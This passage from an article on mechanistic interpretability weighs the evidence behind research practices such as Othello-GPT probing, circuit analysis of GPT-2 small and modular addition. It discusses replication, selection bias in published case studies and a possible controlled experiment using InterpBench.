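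Checking whether an explanation reproduces a network's errors revealed missing parts of the circuit in GPT-2 small. This check works only if the network makes enough errors to study, but Othello-GPT almost never chooses an illegal move, and many networks that do modular addition make no errors.

### Reanalysis by other researchers

Nanda could correct the Othello result quickly because Kenneth Li had released the weights, the games and the code. Nanda writes that the project would have been impossible without them. He also thought from the start that the non-linear probes and the edits based on them were suspiciously powerful, and that simpler tools should work on a network somebody had really understood.

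Small networks are easy to release, but companies often keep their largest models private, so other researchers have to test claims about them on different models. Jacopin ran every experiment on small models using one consumer graphics card, but those results can't establish what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### How good is the evidence for these practices?

The cases in the table are well known because somebody corrected the first hypothesis. First hypotheses that were right attract less attention, and many wrong ones have never been checked. The cases therefore can't show how often first guesses fail. They also can't show how often a practice works, because researchers who inspect hundreds of neurons and learn nothing are less likely to publish. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools.

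The cases are not independent either, because Nanda worked on the studies of Othello, modular addition, permutations and rhyme. Some of the practices may therefore reflect the habits of one researcher and his collaborators. Most of the networks were also small and did tasks with a known correct answer. Some tasks, such as combining permutations, had so few possible inputs that researchers could check them all. Tasks involving ordinary text have no known correct answer and too many possible inputs to check.

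No one appears to have compared these practices in a controlled experiment. Researchers could give several teams networks with hidden algorithms, randomly assign each team a practice, and record how often and how quickly each team identifies the correct algorithm. InterpBench already supplies suitable networks, but results from them might not carry over to algorithms that nobody designed.

Looking for an experiment where two explanations predict different results makes sense for a network of any size, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on counting successes. The advice to begin with single neurons or a task's symmetries has weaker support because it comes from a handful of cases, and the calendar questions are a counterexample to the advice about symmetries.
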